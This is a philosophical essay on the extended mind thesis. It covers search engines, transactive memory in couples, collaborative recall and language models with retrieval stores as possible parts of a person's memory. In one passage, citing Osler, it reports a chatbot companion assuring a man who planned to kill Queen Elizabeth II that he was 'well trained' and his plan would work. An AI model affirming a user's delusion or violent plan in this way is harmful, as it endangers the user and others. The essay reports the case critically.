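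Lew and Flanagin, in *The Influence of Feeling-of-Knowing on Metacognitive Processes in the Digital Media Environment*, tested whether the feeling of knowing is responsible. They also wanted to rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to think one knew an answer all along after seeing it. In their first study, people answered trivia questions until they had failed on five, and rated their feeling of knowing for those five. Some then searched for the answers, some were given them, and some got no answers. The analysis covered 249 people.

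In this study and a second one, searching improved people's opinion of their ability to find information, and the feeling of knowing partly explained why. People with a stronger feeling of knowing also thought better of their memories. This higher opinion of their searching isn't clearly a mistake, since someone who has just found five answers has some reason to think she is good at finding them. Psychologists therefore need to separate confidence in searching from confidence in memory, because only confidence in memory can show that people are confusing searching with remembering.

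Carter and Gordon suggest that even confidence in memory may sometimes be justified. If a person's phone is part of her memory, she isn't confused when she claims to know what she can find on it. They say that whether the phone is part of her memory depends on how she interacts with the information, and they don't think access alone is enough.

Their suggestion doesn't fit two of Ward's results, in which people were mistaken even if the extended view is right. In his third experiment, people predicted how they would do without Google, and they were wrong. If Google had been part of their memory, they should have expected a lower score without it. In the last experiment, people had to report how they had answered a question a short time before, and some who had used the internet said that they hadn't.

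There can be a boundary between memory and the web even if people lose track of it. Two siblings sometimes each sincerely remember being the one who fell into a pond as a child. One of them has probably taken over the other's story, but that doesn't mean they share a single memory or that there is no fact about who fell in. Ward could tell that people had misattributed an answer only because he had an independent record of how they got it. His experiments therefore rely on a distinction between remembering and searching, and they show how easily people confuse the two when the search is fast.

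That difference need not be the boundary of the mind. People can't tell by introspection which part of their brain supplied an answer, yet the parts are distinct and all belong to the same mind. A defender of the extended view could say the same about a brain and a phone. But the confusion doesn't support this view, because people would confuse the two sources just as easily if the phone were only a tool. The extended view doesn't require confusion either, since Clark counts the notebook as part of Otto's mind even though Otto knows he is reading it.

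## Asking another person

When Sonia asked her husband where the museum was, she only had to realise that he would probably know, ask him and listen to the answer. He searched his memory and decided what to tell her. He might have said "53rd Street", or "two blocks from your dentist" if he thought that would help her more. He might also have told her, without being asked, that the museum was closed that day. When Otto looks in his notebook, he finds the line he once wrote, whatever he wants it for.

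In some ways Sonia's husband is more like a memory than a notebook is. If he hears that the museum has moved, he will probably adjust his other beliefs, and when Sonia mentions the dentist, he may bring up the museum before she has thought of it. Otto's closed notebook can't do either, which was one of the best reasons to deny that its entries are beliefs. The address in her husband's brain is clearly a belief, but it is already his.

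### Transactive memory

Before his work on the Google effect, Daniel Wegner studied transactive memory in couples and other close groups. According to *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013), he and two colleagues defined it in 1985 as a group's memory system, made up of the members' own memories and the communication between them. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) gives the example of someone who doesn't know where the candles are but can find them in a blackout by asking her partner.

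The system has its own versions of encoding, storage and retrieval. When a friend invites a couple to dinner on Friday, the partner who looks after their appointments makes a point of remembering it, sometimes after the two have discussed whose job it is. That partner stores the details, while the other stores only who has them. To retrieve the details, the other partner has to remember whom to ask. Wegner and colleagues compare this to computers that share their memories because each keeps a short directory of what the others contain.

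People start the directory with stereotypes, which let them guess what even a stranger might know. They improve it in three main ways. Partners can agree on who will remember what, as when one of them takes over the bills. They can notice who knows more about a subject. They can keep track of who had access to the information, so if Sonia's husband took the call about a party, she will expect him to know the details. Heersmink and Sutton stress Wegner's point that people must also accept responsibility for remembering their share. If each partner thinks the other is remembering a dinner, they may both miss it.

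The directory complicates the comparison with Otto. Clark thinks that explaining Otto's walk by a belief about his notebook adds a needless step, but Wegner's theory explains Sonia's success by this kind of belief, that her husband knows the city. Clark could answer that in a close couple, one partner asks the other without thinking about who knows what, and that Inga also has feelings about what is in her own memory. Those are fair points, but if Sonia's entry for her husband were wrong, she would ask the wrong person, so her belief about him helps explain her success even when she isn't thinking of it.

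### Couples, strangers and an imposed division of labour

Wegner and colleagues tested whether couples have such a system by trying to disrupt it. They recruited 59 couples who had been dating exclusively for at least three months. Some people worked with their own partner and others with an opposite-sex stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences, four to a card, with 30 seconds per card. Every sentence contained an underlined word or phrase from one of seven categories: science, food, spelling, alcohol, history, television and psychology.

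The experimenters told everyone that they would take the memory test as a pair, and asked them not to talk while they studied. They also told some pairs to divide the work, with one person responsible for certain categories and the other for the rest. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the partners went to separate places and wrote down every underlined item they could remember. A pair scored one point for each item that at least one of them recalled:

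| | Average score without assigned categories | Average score with assigned categories |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Couples did better than strangers when left to themselves, but couples who were assigned categories did clearly worse than both strangers and the other couples. The article elsewhere gives the strangers' averages as 25.43 and 30.78. This is probably a mistake, because Wegner and colleagues report that the strangers' gap wasn't statistically significant, and the article's other comparisons suggest that a gap this large would have been.

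They explain the couples' loss as interference. People who have organised material one way often do worse when they have to organise it another way, so the loss suggests that the couples already had a system. Other results fit this explanation. On average, couples agreed about which partner knew more in 5.52 of the seven categories, compared with 4.04 for strangers and 3.5 for guessing. The assignments didn't affect how well couples did the jigsaw, so they hadn't simply made couples less willing to work together.

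But the details fit the theory less well. People in couples did significantly worse than strangers only in categories that they already considered their own and that the experimenters had also assigned to them, recalling 17 per cent of these items while strangers recalled 28 per cent. If the couples' usual division of labour clashed with the new one, they should have had most trouble with categories that normally belonged to their partner. Wegner and colleagues compare the poor recall to a tennis stroke that falters when the player analyses it. They hadn't predicted the result, and it is based on only 21 pairs.

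The couples' advantage without assigned categories was also small, and Wegner and colleagues call it "not particularly robust". It doesn't seem to come from dividing the work either, because couples who had split up the categories should have had fewer duplicates than strangers, and these couples had slightly more. Each partner recalled 18.90 items on average, which makes 37.80 per couple counting duplicates. The couples' average score was 31.40, so both partners recalled about 6.4 of the same items. The same calculation gives about 5 for strangers.

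The experiment also left out the transaction in transactive memory, asking another person for what they remember. The partners didn't talk while they studied, and they took the test separately. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that being with a partner changes what people store, but none about how well they use each other's memories later.

### When remembering together helps

In experiments, people who recall things together often remember less than they would by working separately and combining their answers. Suppose Sonia and her husband each recall 10 words from a list, 4 of them the same. Their pooled score is 16. If they recall 13 together, they have done better than either did alone but worse than the two lists combined. Psychologists call this shortfall collaborative inhibition, and they have found it in younger and older adults and with word lists, stories and photographs.

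According to Marion and Thorley's *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory* (2016), the most widely cited explanation is that people disrupt one another's retrieval strategies. If Sonia is recalling a list of animals by continent and her husband calls out "hamster", she may lose her place, an interruption that a book wouldn't cause. Marion and Thorley found that the effect was larger in bigger groups and in pairs who didn't know each other, which fits this explanation, but some other factors that should matter if the explanation is right made no clear difference.

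A pair's pooled score is a much higher standard than an individual score. The strangers in Wegner's experiment had only just met, yet without assigned categories they recalled an average of 16.31 items each and 27.64 per pair. A pair may therefore remember more than one person does, but that doesn't show it has a memory system. For that, the couple has to remember more together than the same two people do when they are tested separately and their answers are pooled.

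Some older couples benefit from remembering together. Barnier, Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples*, tested 39 healthy couples aged 68 to 90, married for an average of 49 years. Each person first worked alone, learning a list of 24 words, naming as many European countries as possible, and naming friends whom both partners knew. A week later, each couple did the same three tasks together, with a new word list. Collaborating clearly helped them, especially with the countries and the friends. When the researchers tested 32 of the couples again two years later, those who had collaborated well before generally still did.

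Practice may explain part of this benefit, because the joint session always came second and couples benefited most on the two tasks that used the same question both times. Practice is less likely to explain why some couples gained so much more than others, or why the differences lasted. Barnier and colleagues link success partly to how couples talked, particularly when one partner's memory was better than the other's. In an earlier study of 12 couples, those who cued each other and repeated what the other had said tended to do well, while corrections and disagreements hindered them.

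Harris, Barnier and colleagues, in *Going episodic*, note that laboratory psychologists and researchers on ageing have reached contrasting results using different methods. The psychologists compare what people recall together with what they could have recalled separately, while the researchers on ageing ask whether a partner's cues help an older person with everyday tasks. A couple could recall less together than the combined total of what each would recall alone, and still help each other a good deal. In *Reaping what they sow*, by Barnier, Priddis and colleagues, for instance, 20 long-married couples gave more details of past events together than alone. People with Alzheimer's disease have also recalled more about their own lives when their spouses prompted them. If Otto were married, his wife could help him remember for himself, which his notebook can't do.

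Heersmink and Sutton describe a conversation that shows how cueing works. A wife asks her husband what shows they saw on their honeymoon, more than 40 years earlier. He remembers that one was a musical. She adds that the singer John Hanson was in it, and he then recalls the title, *Desert Song*, which she recognises at once. She couldn't recall the title herself, and he apparently needed the singer's name to remember it.

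### Whose belief is it?

Clark and Chalmers say that what matters in such relationships is "a high degree of trust, reliance, and accessibility". They think very interdependent couples may meet this standard, and that a secretary, an accountant or the waiter at a favourite restaurant may meet it within a limited domain. Clark's later conditions, however, usually exclude other people.

The waiter is supposed to store a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and perhaps even his desires. If the customer orders his usual, the duck, and the waiter misremembers and brings fish, the customer will send it back. But when Twin Otto's notebook has the wrong street in it, he walks to the wrong street. The customer evidently has a preference of his own that he can check the waiter's memory against. The example works better if the customer has forgotten what the dish is called and would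 eat whatever the waiter brought, but few regular customers are like that.

Clark and Chalmers also consider a patient who defers to his doctor. They borrow the patient from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who imagined a man convinced he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge says the man's belief is false, because in his community the word "arthritis" applies only to joints. Clark and Chalmers suggest that if the man always relied on his doctor in deciding what to do about the disease, he might have something like a true belief that he has some other disease. This is hard to accept, because the doctor's knowledge would guide his treatment but little else he did. He would still tell his friends that he had arthritis and read articles about it.

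The case of John Wooden, the coach whose wife recognised people for him, is the most convincing of their examples because it is real and she helped him so regularly. But it is difficult to say what he believed beforehand. When a man crossed the lobby towards them, Nell Wooden recognised him and told her husband his name. Wooden might not have realised he had met the man before. Because she recognised the man as well as storing his name, the case shows a shared process well, but it is a poor example of a belief Wooden already held.

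Perhaps the belief belongs to the couple instead. People do say things like "the Woodens knew everyone", and Wegner regarded transactive memory as a property of the group. In the honeymoon conversation, the couple together retrieved a title that neither partner could produce before they talked, but it doesn't follow that the couple believed anything that neither partner did. The simplest explanation is that the husband had stored the title and his wife had stored a cue for it. Farkas's example of the fifth line of a poem has the same structure, except that one person has both the line and the cue.

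A belief also has to guide somebody's actions. When a couple plans a holiday, it can be useful to say that the couple believes the flight is at noon, since they will act on this together. But Sonia goes to the museum by herself. The belief she forms when she hears the answer explains her route, and attributing a belief to the couple would add nothing to that explanation. So psychologists can treat the couple as a system that encodes, stores and retrieves information without also treating it as a third believer.

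### Refusal, deception and testimony

The remaining possibility is that Sonia already had a belief about the address, stored in her husband's brain. The main objection is that he has beliefs and aims of his own. Suppose he is planning a surprise party for her. If his memory held her beliefs, she would already believe that there was going to be a party.

A defender of the extended view can answer that what he knows about the party fails the test of accessibility, because he wouldn't tell her. His memory holds her beliefs only on subjects he would tell her about. This avoids the absurd result, but it makes her beliefs depend on his decisions. If he decided one morning to surprise her with a trip to the museum and to keep the address secret until then, she would stop believing that it was on 53rd Street, even though nothing had changed in her head or in his memory of the address. On Clark's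 account, Otto can also lose his beliefs suddenly, but only because he himself stops trusting his notebook.

Deception raises a further problem. Suppose the husband believes the museum is on 53rd Street but plans to tell Sonia it is on 51st, to keep her away from it. She trusts him completely and would walk to 51st Street. If the role his memory plays for her determines what she believes, then she already believes the museum is on 51st Street, though he doesn't. His readiness to give that answer, rather than his memory of the address, would play the role of her belief. This difference is easy to overlook when he is honest, because his answer then matches his memory. It doesn't arise with a notebook, because Otto acts on the same words that the notebook contains.

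The reply is that none of this matters if the couple are honest with each other. If Sonia's husband always tells her what he knows about the city, and she always accepts it, his private aims make no difference to where she walks. Clark also allowed that one person might have access to another's stored memories, so the address could be her belief as well as his. And many people's brains are less dependable than a good spouse. If only the role the information plays for the asker counts, a partner's free will is one more thing that could make it unreliable, just as surgery or drinking can make a person's own memory unreliable.

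We can use the parity principle to test this reply. If Sonia's husband, with all his opinions and plans, were somehow inside her skull, she would ask him when she wanted an address. He would usually answer, but he could refuse or lie. Most people would probably say that somebody else in her head knew where the museum was, not that she already knew it herself. So his location isn't what makes us reluctant to count his memories as hers, and Clark and Chalmers can't dismiss that reluctance as a prejudice about the skull.

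The verdict is less certain if the husband can't refuse or lie and has no interest in doing so, but he would then be much more like a spare memory than a husband. A real partner's agency seems a good reason to deny that his beliefs are also the asker's, at least in ordinary marriages. It is no reason to deny that two people can remember something together, because remembering together can depend on the choices of both.

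An answer from another person is also testimony, which is supported differently from a memory. If a friend asks how they know the address, Inga can say that she has been there, but Sonia has to say that her husband told her. What Sonia learns depends on his evidence and honesty, and she can ask him how sure he is, when he last went, or whether he means the main entrance. He can give his reasons or withdraw what he said, and she can blame him if he was careless.

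These questions separate testimony from memory less sharply than they seem to. People also question their own memories, as in Michaelian's account of how they judge where a memory came from. Otto's trust in his notebook required only that he didn't normally check it, and Sonia may accept her husband's answers just as readily. Blame isn't obviously part of what makes something a belief, either. Honesty is the more important difference. Sonia's husband could have a motive for misleading her, which Inga doesn't have to consider when she doubts a memory.

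### Is the web a transactive partner?

The psychologist Adrian Ward argued in 2013 that the web is a better transactive partner than a person, because it is almost always available and knows more than any friend. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner had already claimed that people rely on computers through the same processes by which they rely on one another. But Heersmink and Sutton point out that the Google effect experiments didn't involve using the web.

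Heersmink and Sutton go through Wegner's processes in turn. People do build up a directory of the web. For example, someone who has never seen the Wikipedia article on Barack Obama can be confident that there is one. But nobody negotiates with the web about who should remember what, and most of its information was there before the user arrived. People do hand information over to online calendars and similar services, and Heersmink and Sutton find the comparison more natural there. They conclude that each process occurs somewhere on the web, but never all of them on a single page.

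Sonia's dependence on the web also runs in only one direction, since nothing is left off the web just because she already knows it. Her husband, by contrast, keeps track of what she knows. He may not bother to learn their friends' birthdays because she remembers them, and he can jog her memory of the museum by mentioning the café where they had lunch.

Search engines do keep some record of their users. When Heersmink typed "cog" into Google, two of the suggestions came from his own earlier searches and two from other people's. These suggestions work as cues, but a list of past searches shows only what he wanted to find out, not what he learned or has since forgotten. A spouse can often tell what someone learned or forgot because the two of them talked about it afterwards.

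So the web isn't a transactive partner in Wegner's sense, although its users treat it as one when they keep track of what it contains. This counts against a theory about how people share remembering, but not against the extended view, because Otto's notebook has no record of what Otto knows either, and Clark and Chalmers never required one.

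## Language models as stores and as users of stores

Walter could also have asked a chatbot where the museum is. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, which adjusts billions of numbers called weights. The weights hold a great deal of information, but nobody could find a sentence about 53rd Street by reading them, as they could by reading Otto's notebook. Many chatbots also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds relevant passages in a set of documents and the model answers with those passages added to its input.

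In the museum case, Walter can therefore use a language model as a store, or the model can take Otto's place and use a store of its own.

### A store that composes its answers

Otto's notebook returns the line he wrote, while a language model composes a new answer each time. Inga also reconstructs what she remembers, so this removes one reason to deny that an external store is like memory. Popple complained that notebook entries can't express doubt, but a model's answer can.

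But because a language model composes its answers, the claim about belief is harder to state. Clark and Chalmers could point to a line in the notebook and call it Otto's belief. Before Walter types his question, there is no such line, only weights that would produce an answer. If one wording of the question would get him "53rd Street" and another "54th Street", it isn't clear which he is supposed to have believed beforehand. The problem mostly disappears when a model's answers are stable, as they probably are for the address of a famous museum.

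Clark returned to the subject in a 2025 article in Nature Communications, *Extending minds with generative AI*. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, summarises the article as arguing that language models are candidates for the close coupling that an extended mind requires. According to New Scientist, Clark also worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. Otto could lose his notebook too, but an outage could deprive millions of people of the same store at once.

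A chatbot may also agree with a user's false belief and add to it, whereas Otto's notebook only preserves the mistakes he writes down. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that he was a trained assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot assured him that he was "well trained" and that his plan would work. Osler argues that a delusion like this can be spread across a person and a system, and that the chatbot is both a tool for thinking and something like another person, whose agreement makes a belief seem shared.

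The second part seems to explain most of the danger. A human friend who encouraged Chail could have done similar harm without becoming part of his mind. Osler doesn't need a sharp boundary, because she treats integration as a matter of degree, as Heersmink and Sutton do.

### Trusting an answer that ought to be checked

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that a language model fails Clark's trust and access conditions when people use it well. Otto accepts what he reads in his notebook without checking it, but a sensible person checks a model's answers. Margondai and colleagues conclude that such a model is "consulted, not extended", and prefer to call it an AI extender, a term from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold that doesn't require automatic endorsement.

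Their evidence includes a 2024 study in which language models' stated confidence was mostly 80 to 100 per cent, whether or not the answers were right. They also cite a theoretical argument that even a well-calibrated model must produce made-up answers about rare facts at some minimum rate. Osler adds an example from April 2025, when lawyers for the AI company Anthropic used its model, Claude, to format legal citations and Claude introduced errors.

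Much of this evidence comes from older models, so it is a poor guide to how often current models are wrong. The more recent *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) tested four OpenAI models from the GPT-5 series on planning a trip. Early in the conversation, a user stated five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, and at the end asked the model to list them. The models could see only the last four messages, but they could save facts to a store and search it.

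Without the store, the models recalled no requirements unless Khan and Lipizzi had told them to restate the whole list in every reply. With the store, their average recall ranged from 3.6 to 4.8 out of five. In all 20 runs, the final answer contained exactly the requirements that the search had returned, so none were lost in writing the answer. The models had saved some requirements several times in different words, and these copies crowded others out of the eight results that each search returned. When Khan and Lipizzi blocked most of the duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5. Similar entries had interfered with one another, which Rupert expected external records to avoid.

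The task was small, but it suggests that a current model can be quite dependable when given the relevant facts. This matters for Margondai and colleagues' argument because how much a person should check an answer depends on the question and on where the answer comes from. Clark's condition of automatic endorsement, as *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* also points out, permits roughly as much checking as people give their own memories.

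So the argument excludes a model from a careful user's mind only on subjects where the model's answers need more checking than a memory does. Walter can probably accept the museum's address at once. He should be more careful about the opening hours of a small café, but the model may state both with equal confidence. Otto at least knows that he wrote every line in his notebook.

### Digital Andy

A model that searches documents looks rather like Otto with his notebook. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) explore the comparison in *ChatGPT, extended* by describing Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. It draws on 58 of his publications, which total nearly a million words. Smart and colleagues divided the text into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections. An embedding model turned each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, giving similar lists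 to pieces with similar meanings.

When someone asks a question, an app turns it into numbers in the same way and finds the 20 closest paragraphs or the five closest sections. It then sends the question and these passages to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The question works as a cue, and the model's weights don't change.

Smart and colleagues asked 20 questions with each kind of passage, and again with no retrieval. When asked "Who is Otto?", the model identified the man with the notebook if it had retrieval, but otherwise remarked on the Germanic origins of the name. Only the paragraph version correctly answered an extra question about Clark's cat, Lolo, because a numerical summary of a long section tends to lose such details.

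When Smart and colleagues turned retrieval off and told the model to impersonate Clark, it surprisingly identified Otto correctly, and some of its other answers were nearly as good as Digital Andy's. Evidently the weights already held some of Clark's philosophy. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem, because Otto, unlike the model, presumably can't recall the museum's address without his notebook.

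They reply with a new version of Inga, who remembers the address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. If the entry guides her as it guides Otto, they see no reason to treat her lookup differently from his. They add that people who can multiply in their heads sometimes use paper, and that having the choice doesn't change what they do on paper. This is a good reply about processes, but it helps less with beliefs. This Inga would have believed the address without the notebook, so we don't need the entry to explain what she believed before she looked.

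Smart and colleagues take a second difference, the agency problem, more seriously. Otto reaches for his notebook himself, but Digital Andy's model receives passages that the app has already chosen. The app begins and ends every exchange, so we could equally regard the model as part of the app's extended system. They conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, though they add in a note that this is the lead author's view and that the three of them disagree about how much the problem matters.

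That verdict depends on what we take Digital Andy to be. Smart and colleagues first define it as the model together with the retrieved passages, which puts the passages inside the system from the start. They reach the negative verdict by treating the model alone as the one that remembers. Requiring the one who remembers to start the search also seems too strict, since Inga may think of the museum without trying to. But her own brain prompts that memory, and whether the app belongs to the model in a similar way is part of what we are trying to find out.

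Newer systems largely avoid the agency problem. In active retrieval-augmented generation, the model drafts an answer, and the system runs a search if the model gave its own words low probabilities, a sign that the answer may be poor. This check resembles the feeling of knowing, which helps Inga decide whether to keep trying to remember or take out her phone. Smart and colleagues think that such a system also deals with redundancy, because it searches only when the model's weights are unlikely to be enough.

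### A boundary set by access time

Khan and Lipizzi treat the parity principle as an engineering target. They study agents, which are language models that work through a task in repeated steps of about a second. A store that runs inside the agent's own program can answer in about 100 microseconds, whereas a database on a distant computer takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times as long. Khan and Lipizzi argue that the fast store can count as part of the agent's working memory, while the agent has to consult the slow one as an outside service.

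If a step takes *r* seconds, a lookup takes *c* seconds, and lookups may take up a share *β* of the total time, the agent can make *β*/(1 − *β*) × *r*/*c* lookups per step. With one-second steps and a tenth of the total time for lookups, it can make about 950 lookups per step if each takes 117 microseconds, including the time to turn the query into numbers, and about one if each takes 110 milliseconds.

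To test whether speed affects results, they had two models triage 24 security alerts over four turns. Half the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones, and the models could see only the last four exchanges. Before each investigation, a program checked the store for a match, but only if the lookup fitted a budget of 100 milliseconds per turn. Each figure for repeated investigations is an average over five runs:

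| Delay added to each lookup | Lookups that fitted the budget | Repeats by GPT-5 nano, out of 12 | Repeats by GPT-5 mini, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 milliseconds | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 milliseconds | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 milliseconds | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 milliseconds | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 milliseconds | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The trend is clear, but it follows largely from the time budget. A 110-millisecond lookup can't fit into 100 milliseconds, so in the last row the program never checked the store. The store would have given the same answers at every speed. Otto would also make more mistakes if he had too little time to open his notebook, and we wouldn't learn from this whether the notebook was part of his mind.

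Speed wasn't essential to good performance either. When the models received the store's contents once at the start of each turn, they repeated only 0.6 and 0.4 investigations on average, which wasn't significantly worse than checking the fast store every time. In the trip-planning task, models that had no store but restated every requirement in each reply recalled all five in every run. Restating used more resources as the conversation grew longer, and over 25 turns the store used fewer. Khan developed the fast store used in these experiments, so he has an interest in showing that speed matters.

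Khan and Lipizzi claim that a fast enough store does the same job as the text in a model's context window, at the level of detail where engineers already call that text the model's working memory. They concede Adams and Aizawa's point that no measurement of coupling can show that a store is part of a cognitive process, and they say that a fast store becomes working memory only if the agent's program consults it regularly.

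Even so, Khan and Lipizzi's threshold is an odd place to draw a boundary of the mind. They accept that Otto's notebook, which takes seconds to consult, can count as long-term memory. A database that returns a result in a tenth of a second should then qualify too, and access time would separate two kinds of memory instead of separating memory from tools. Clark and Chalmers's example of Lucy, who retrieves the address slowly but still believes it, also suggests that speed matters less to belief than the threshold implies.

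### An index that a model sometimes ignores

Mainen measures how the organisation of a store affects a model's search. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had to find the random string paired with a given key, which was also a random string. The store held ten items per page, and the model had to request each page. In one version the pages were in random order, and in another the model could also request an index showing which keys were on which page.

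With 500 items on 50 pages, the model opened a median of 21 pages without the index and one with it. When Mainen scrambled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94 to 58 per cent, which is good evidence that the model had been relying on the index. A newer model, GPT-5.4, needed only five pages when they were in order but had no index, because it could keep halving the possibilities. With the index, it opened one.

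The results changed when the store contained facts about familiar words from an encyclopedia. Mainen used a two-level index here, with one list of sections and another of the pages in each section. With 200 entries, accuracy was only 27 per cent, and in 22 of 30 trials the model used its whole allowance of text. In most trials it never opened a page of entries. With 500 entries, accuracy was 43 per cent. Mainen attributes these results to the model generating plausible answers from its weights and bypassing the store.

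Mainen blames the familiar content, because the same two-level index worked perfectly with a simple list of numbers. But with an ordinary one-level index, the model found every encyclopedia fact among 200 entries and 90 per cent among 500. So familiarity alone didn't cause the failure, which apparently also required a more complicated index. Mainen reports GPT-5.4 results only for random strings, so the paper doesn't show whether newer models have the same problem.

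The failure makes the redundancy problem a practical one. Smart and colleagues said that information in the weights would undermine their case only if the model ignored what was in the store, and GPT-4o mini seems to have done that. Gray and Fu's students also relied on imperfect memories when they could get the right information with one click, but this saved them a fraction of a second. The model saved nothing and, with 500 entries, used about 50 times as much text as it did with the numbers.

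Mainen thinks a model with an indexed store is a different cognitive system from the model alone, provided the model actually consults the store. This condition resembles Clark's requirement that a person typically use the store, and engineers can test whether a model meets it.

### Beliefs to extend

Walter's chatbot doesn't need beliefs of its own to serve as his store, any more than Otto's notebook does. If it had beliefs and aims, it would be more like Sonia's husband, whose independence was a reason to deny that his memories were also hers. But a model that takes Otto's place must have beliefs for us to conclude that some of them are in its documents.

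Measuring how much a system relies on something outside it doesn't show that the thing is part of its memory, or that the system has beliefs. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines external memory for very simple programs that learn from rewards. A program externalises memory if it would need more internal capacity to do equally well without some helpful trace in its surroundings. In one experiment, where programs had to find a goal on a grid of 169 squares, a program with 16 weights for each possible move earned more reward when it could see the shortest path than a program with 64 weights earned when no path was shown. The researchers had drawn the path, so it was more like a signpost than a memory. Few people would say that a program this simple believes anything, although it meets the definition.

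Whether language models have beliefs is a separate dispute. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* presents an argument that they do. People can predict what a chatbot will write by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals, and perhaps the best explanation is that the chatbot has something like them. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* (2026) holds instead that these models have no belief states about the world. Successful prediction is fairly weak evidence by itself, because people also predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. But the argument from prediction at least concerns belief, unlike access times and page counts.

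Smart and colleagues say it is far from clear that we should ascribe beliefs to Digital Andy. They invite doubtful readers to think of retrieval as extended computation instead of extended cognition. This claim is safe, because everyone accepts that a computation can be spread across several machines, but it leaves out what made the extended mind controversial.

Some engineers' descriptions fit complementarity better than parity. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), an external memory changes the model's task from recalling something to finding and recognising it, and the model and the memory each do the part they do best. That is a good reason to build such a store, whether or not it resembles what is in the weights.

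Mainen claims parity on the grounds that an indexed store does for a model what a larger window of visible text would do. Even if the two serve the same function, the parity principle requires only that they be treated alike. Clark and Chalmers could begin with Inga because nearly everyone agrees that she had a belief about the address before she recalled it. There is no such agreement about a model's weights or the text in front of it, so someone who denies that those contain beliefs can accept everything Mainen measured and also deny that the stored documents contain beliefs.

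## Unread books, the whole web and where to stop

The objection from cognitive bloat is that the parity argument would make far too much of the world part of a person's mind. If a notebook can hold Otto's beliefs, it isn't obvious why Greta's guidebook can't hold hers. She had the museum's address in her bag before she looked it up, could find it quickly, and would have accepted it. The same is true of every other entry in the book. If its street index lists 8,500 names, Greta may have acquired 8,500 beliefs about New York when she bought it, most of them about streets she will never think of. The problem is larger for Walter, whose phone can reach more pages than anyone could read. In *Superdupersizing the Mind*, the philosopher Allen-Hermanson asks why anyone who counts the notebook as part of the mind should exclude a telephone directory, the web or even natural things that people learn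 from.

Clark and Chalmers themselves asked whether a person believes what is on the page in front of her before she reads it. They also raised the case of the villagers in the novel *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, who forget the names of things and hang labels on everything. They didn't think all such questions had definite answers. They wrote that the notion of belief gradually stops applying as a case loses the features that make Otto's so clear, such as constant use and easy access.

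This deals well enough with Greta, who has only just bought her guidebook, but it doesn't help with an enormous store that someone uses as constantly as Otto uses his notebook.

### The explosion of knowledge

Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, gives Otto a phone, which he carries alongside his notebook for a month. He finds that typing "MoMA New York" brings up the address faster and more reliably than leafing through his notes, so he gets rid of the notebook. It would be strange to say that he forgot the museum's address by switching to a better way to find it. But if he still believes the address because Google will give it to him, he also believes the address of almost every other major museum in the world.

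Ludwig argues that the same goes for Laura, who checks facts on Wikipedia out of habit. She would know the populations of thousands of cities and the birth dates of politicians she has never heard of. The condition of easy access limits this a little, but would still leave her with millions of beliefs. Laura knows that an article about a person gives the date of birth in its first sentence, so she can find out that Charles Darwin was born in 1809 at least as quickly as Otto can find an entry. Ludwig doesn't count her as already believing that Darwin became secretary of the Geological Society in 1838, because she would have to search through the article to learn it.

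Requiring past endorsement would prevent this, because Laura has never consciously accepted most of what is on Wikipedia. Clark has said that dropping this requirement would allow what many people would consider "an unwelcome explosion of potential dispositional beliefs", or standing beliefs. But Laura's forgotten edits were already a problem for the requirement, and Ludwig adds another by imagining her twin on another planet. Laura once checked the population of Guadalajara and left it unchanged because it was up to date. On the twin planet the figure was out of date, so Twin-Laura corrected it. Neither remembers checking the figure, and both now look it up in the same way. If past endorsement matters, only Twin-Laura knows the population of her Guadalajara.

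Ludwig considers whether a condition about history could still be useful to science, as common ancestry is when biologists classify species. Ancestry explains much of how organisms differ, but he can't see what psychologists would explain by separating Laura from her twin. He seems right about belief, but the requirement may fit remembering better, since nobody remembers a fact she never learned. Greta therefore can't have remembered the address, whatever we say about what she believed.

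Ludwig also thinks that Rowlands's test for cognitive processes admits Wikipedia. When Laura looks something up, she makes information available to herself, and lookups are as much a part of her routines as they are of Otto's. But this shows only that her looking things up may be part of her thinking. Rowlands denies that notebook entries are beliefs, so he can accept that Laura thinks with Wikipedia while she is using it and still deny that she believes what is in the articles she hasn't opened. Bloat is mainly a problem for extended belief, because a process has to happen before it can be part of anyone's thinking. Greta looks up only one of her 8,500 streets, so only that lookup could be part of hers.

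If no acceptable condition excludes the web, defenders of extended belief must accept the explosion, which Ludwig suggests may be less absurd than it sounds. People who always carry a phone have changed how they think and remember, and perhaps they do know a vast number of simple facts. But that doesn't mean they understand complicated subjects. Laura might know many facts about Darwin without understanding his work.

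The distinction is a good one, but the simple facts make the result hard to believe. Suppose Laura reads in a newspaper that Guadalajara has 50,000 inhabitants. Someone who believed the true figure, which is well over a million, would probably notice the mistake. Laura won't, unless something prompts her to check, because her supposed belief has no effect until she looks it up. The same is true of most of the entries in Otto's notebook, so anyone who rejects Laura's millions of beliefs for this reason has a reason to reject Otto's too.

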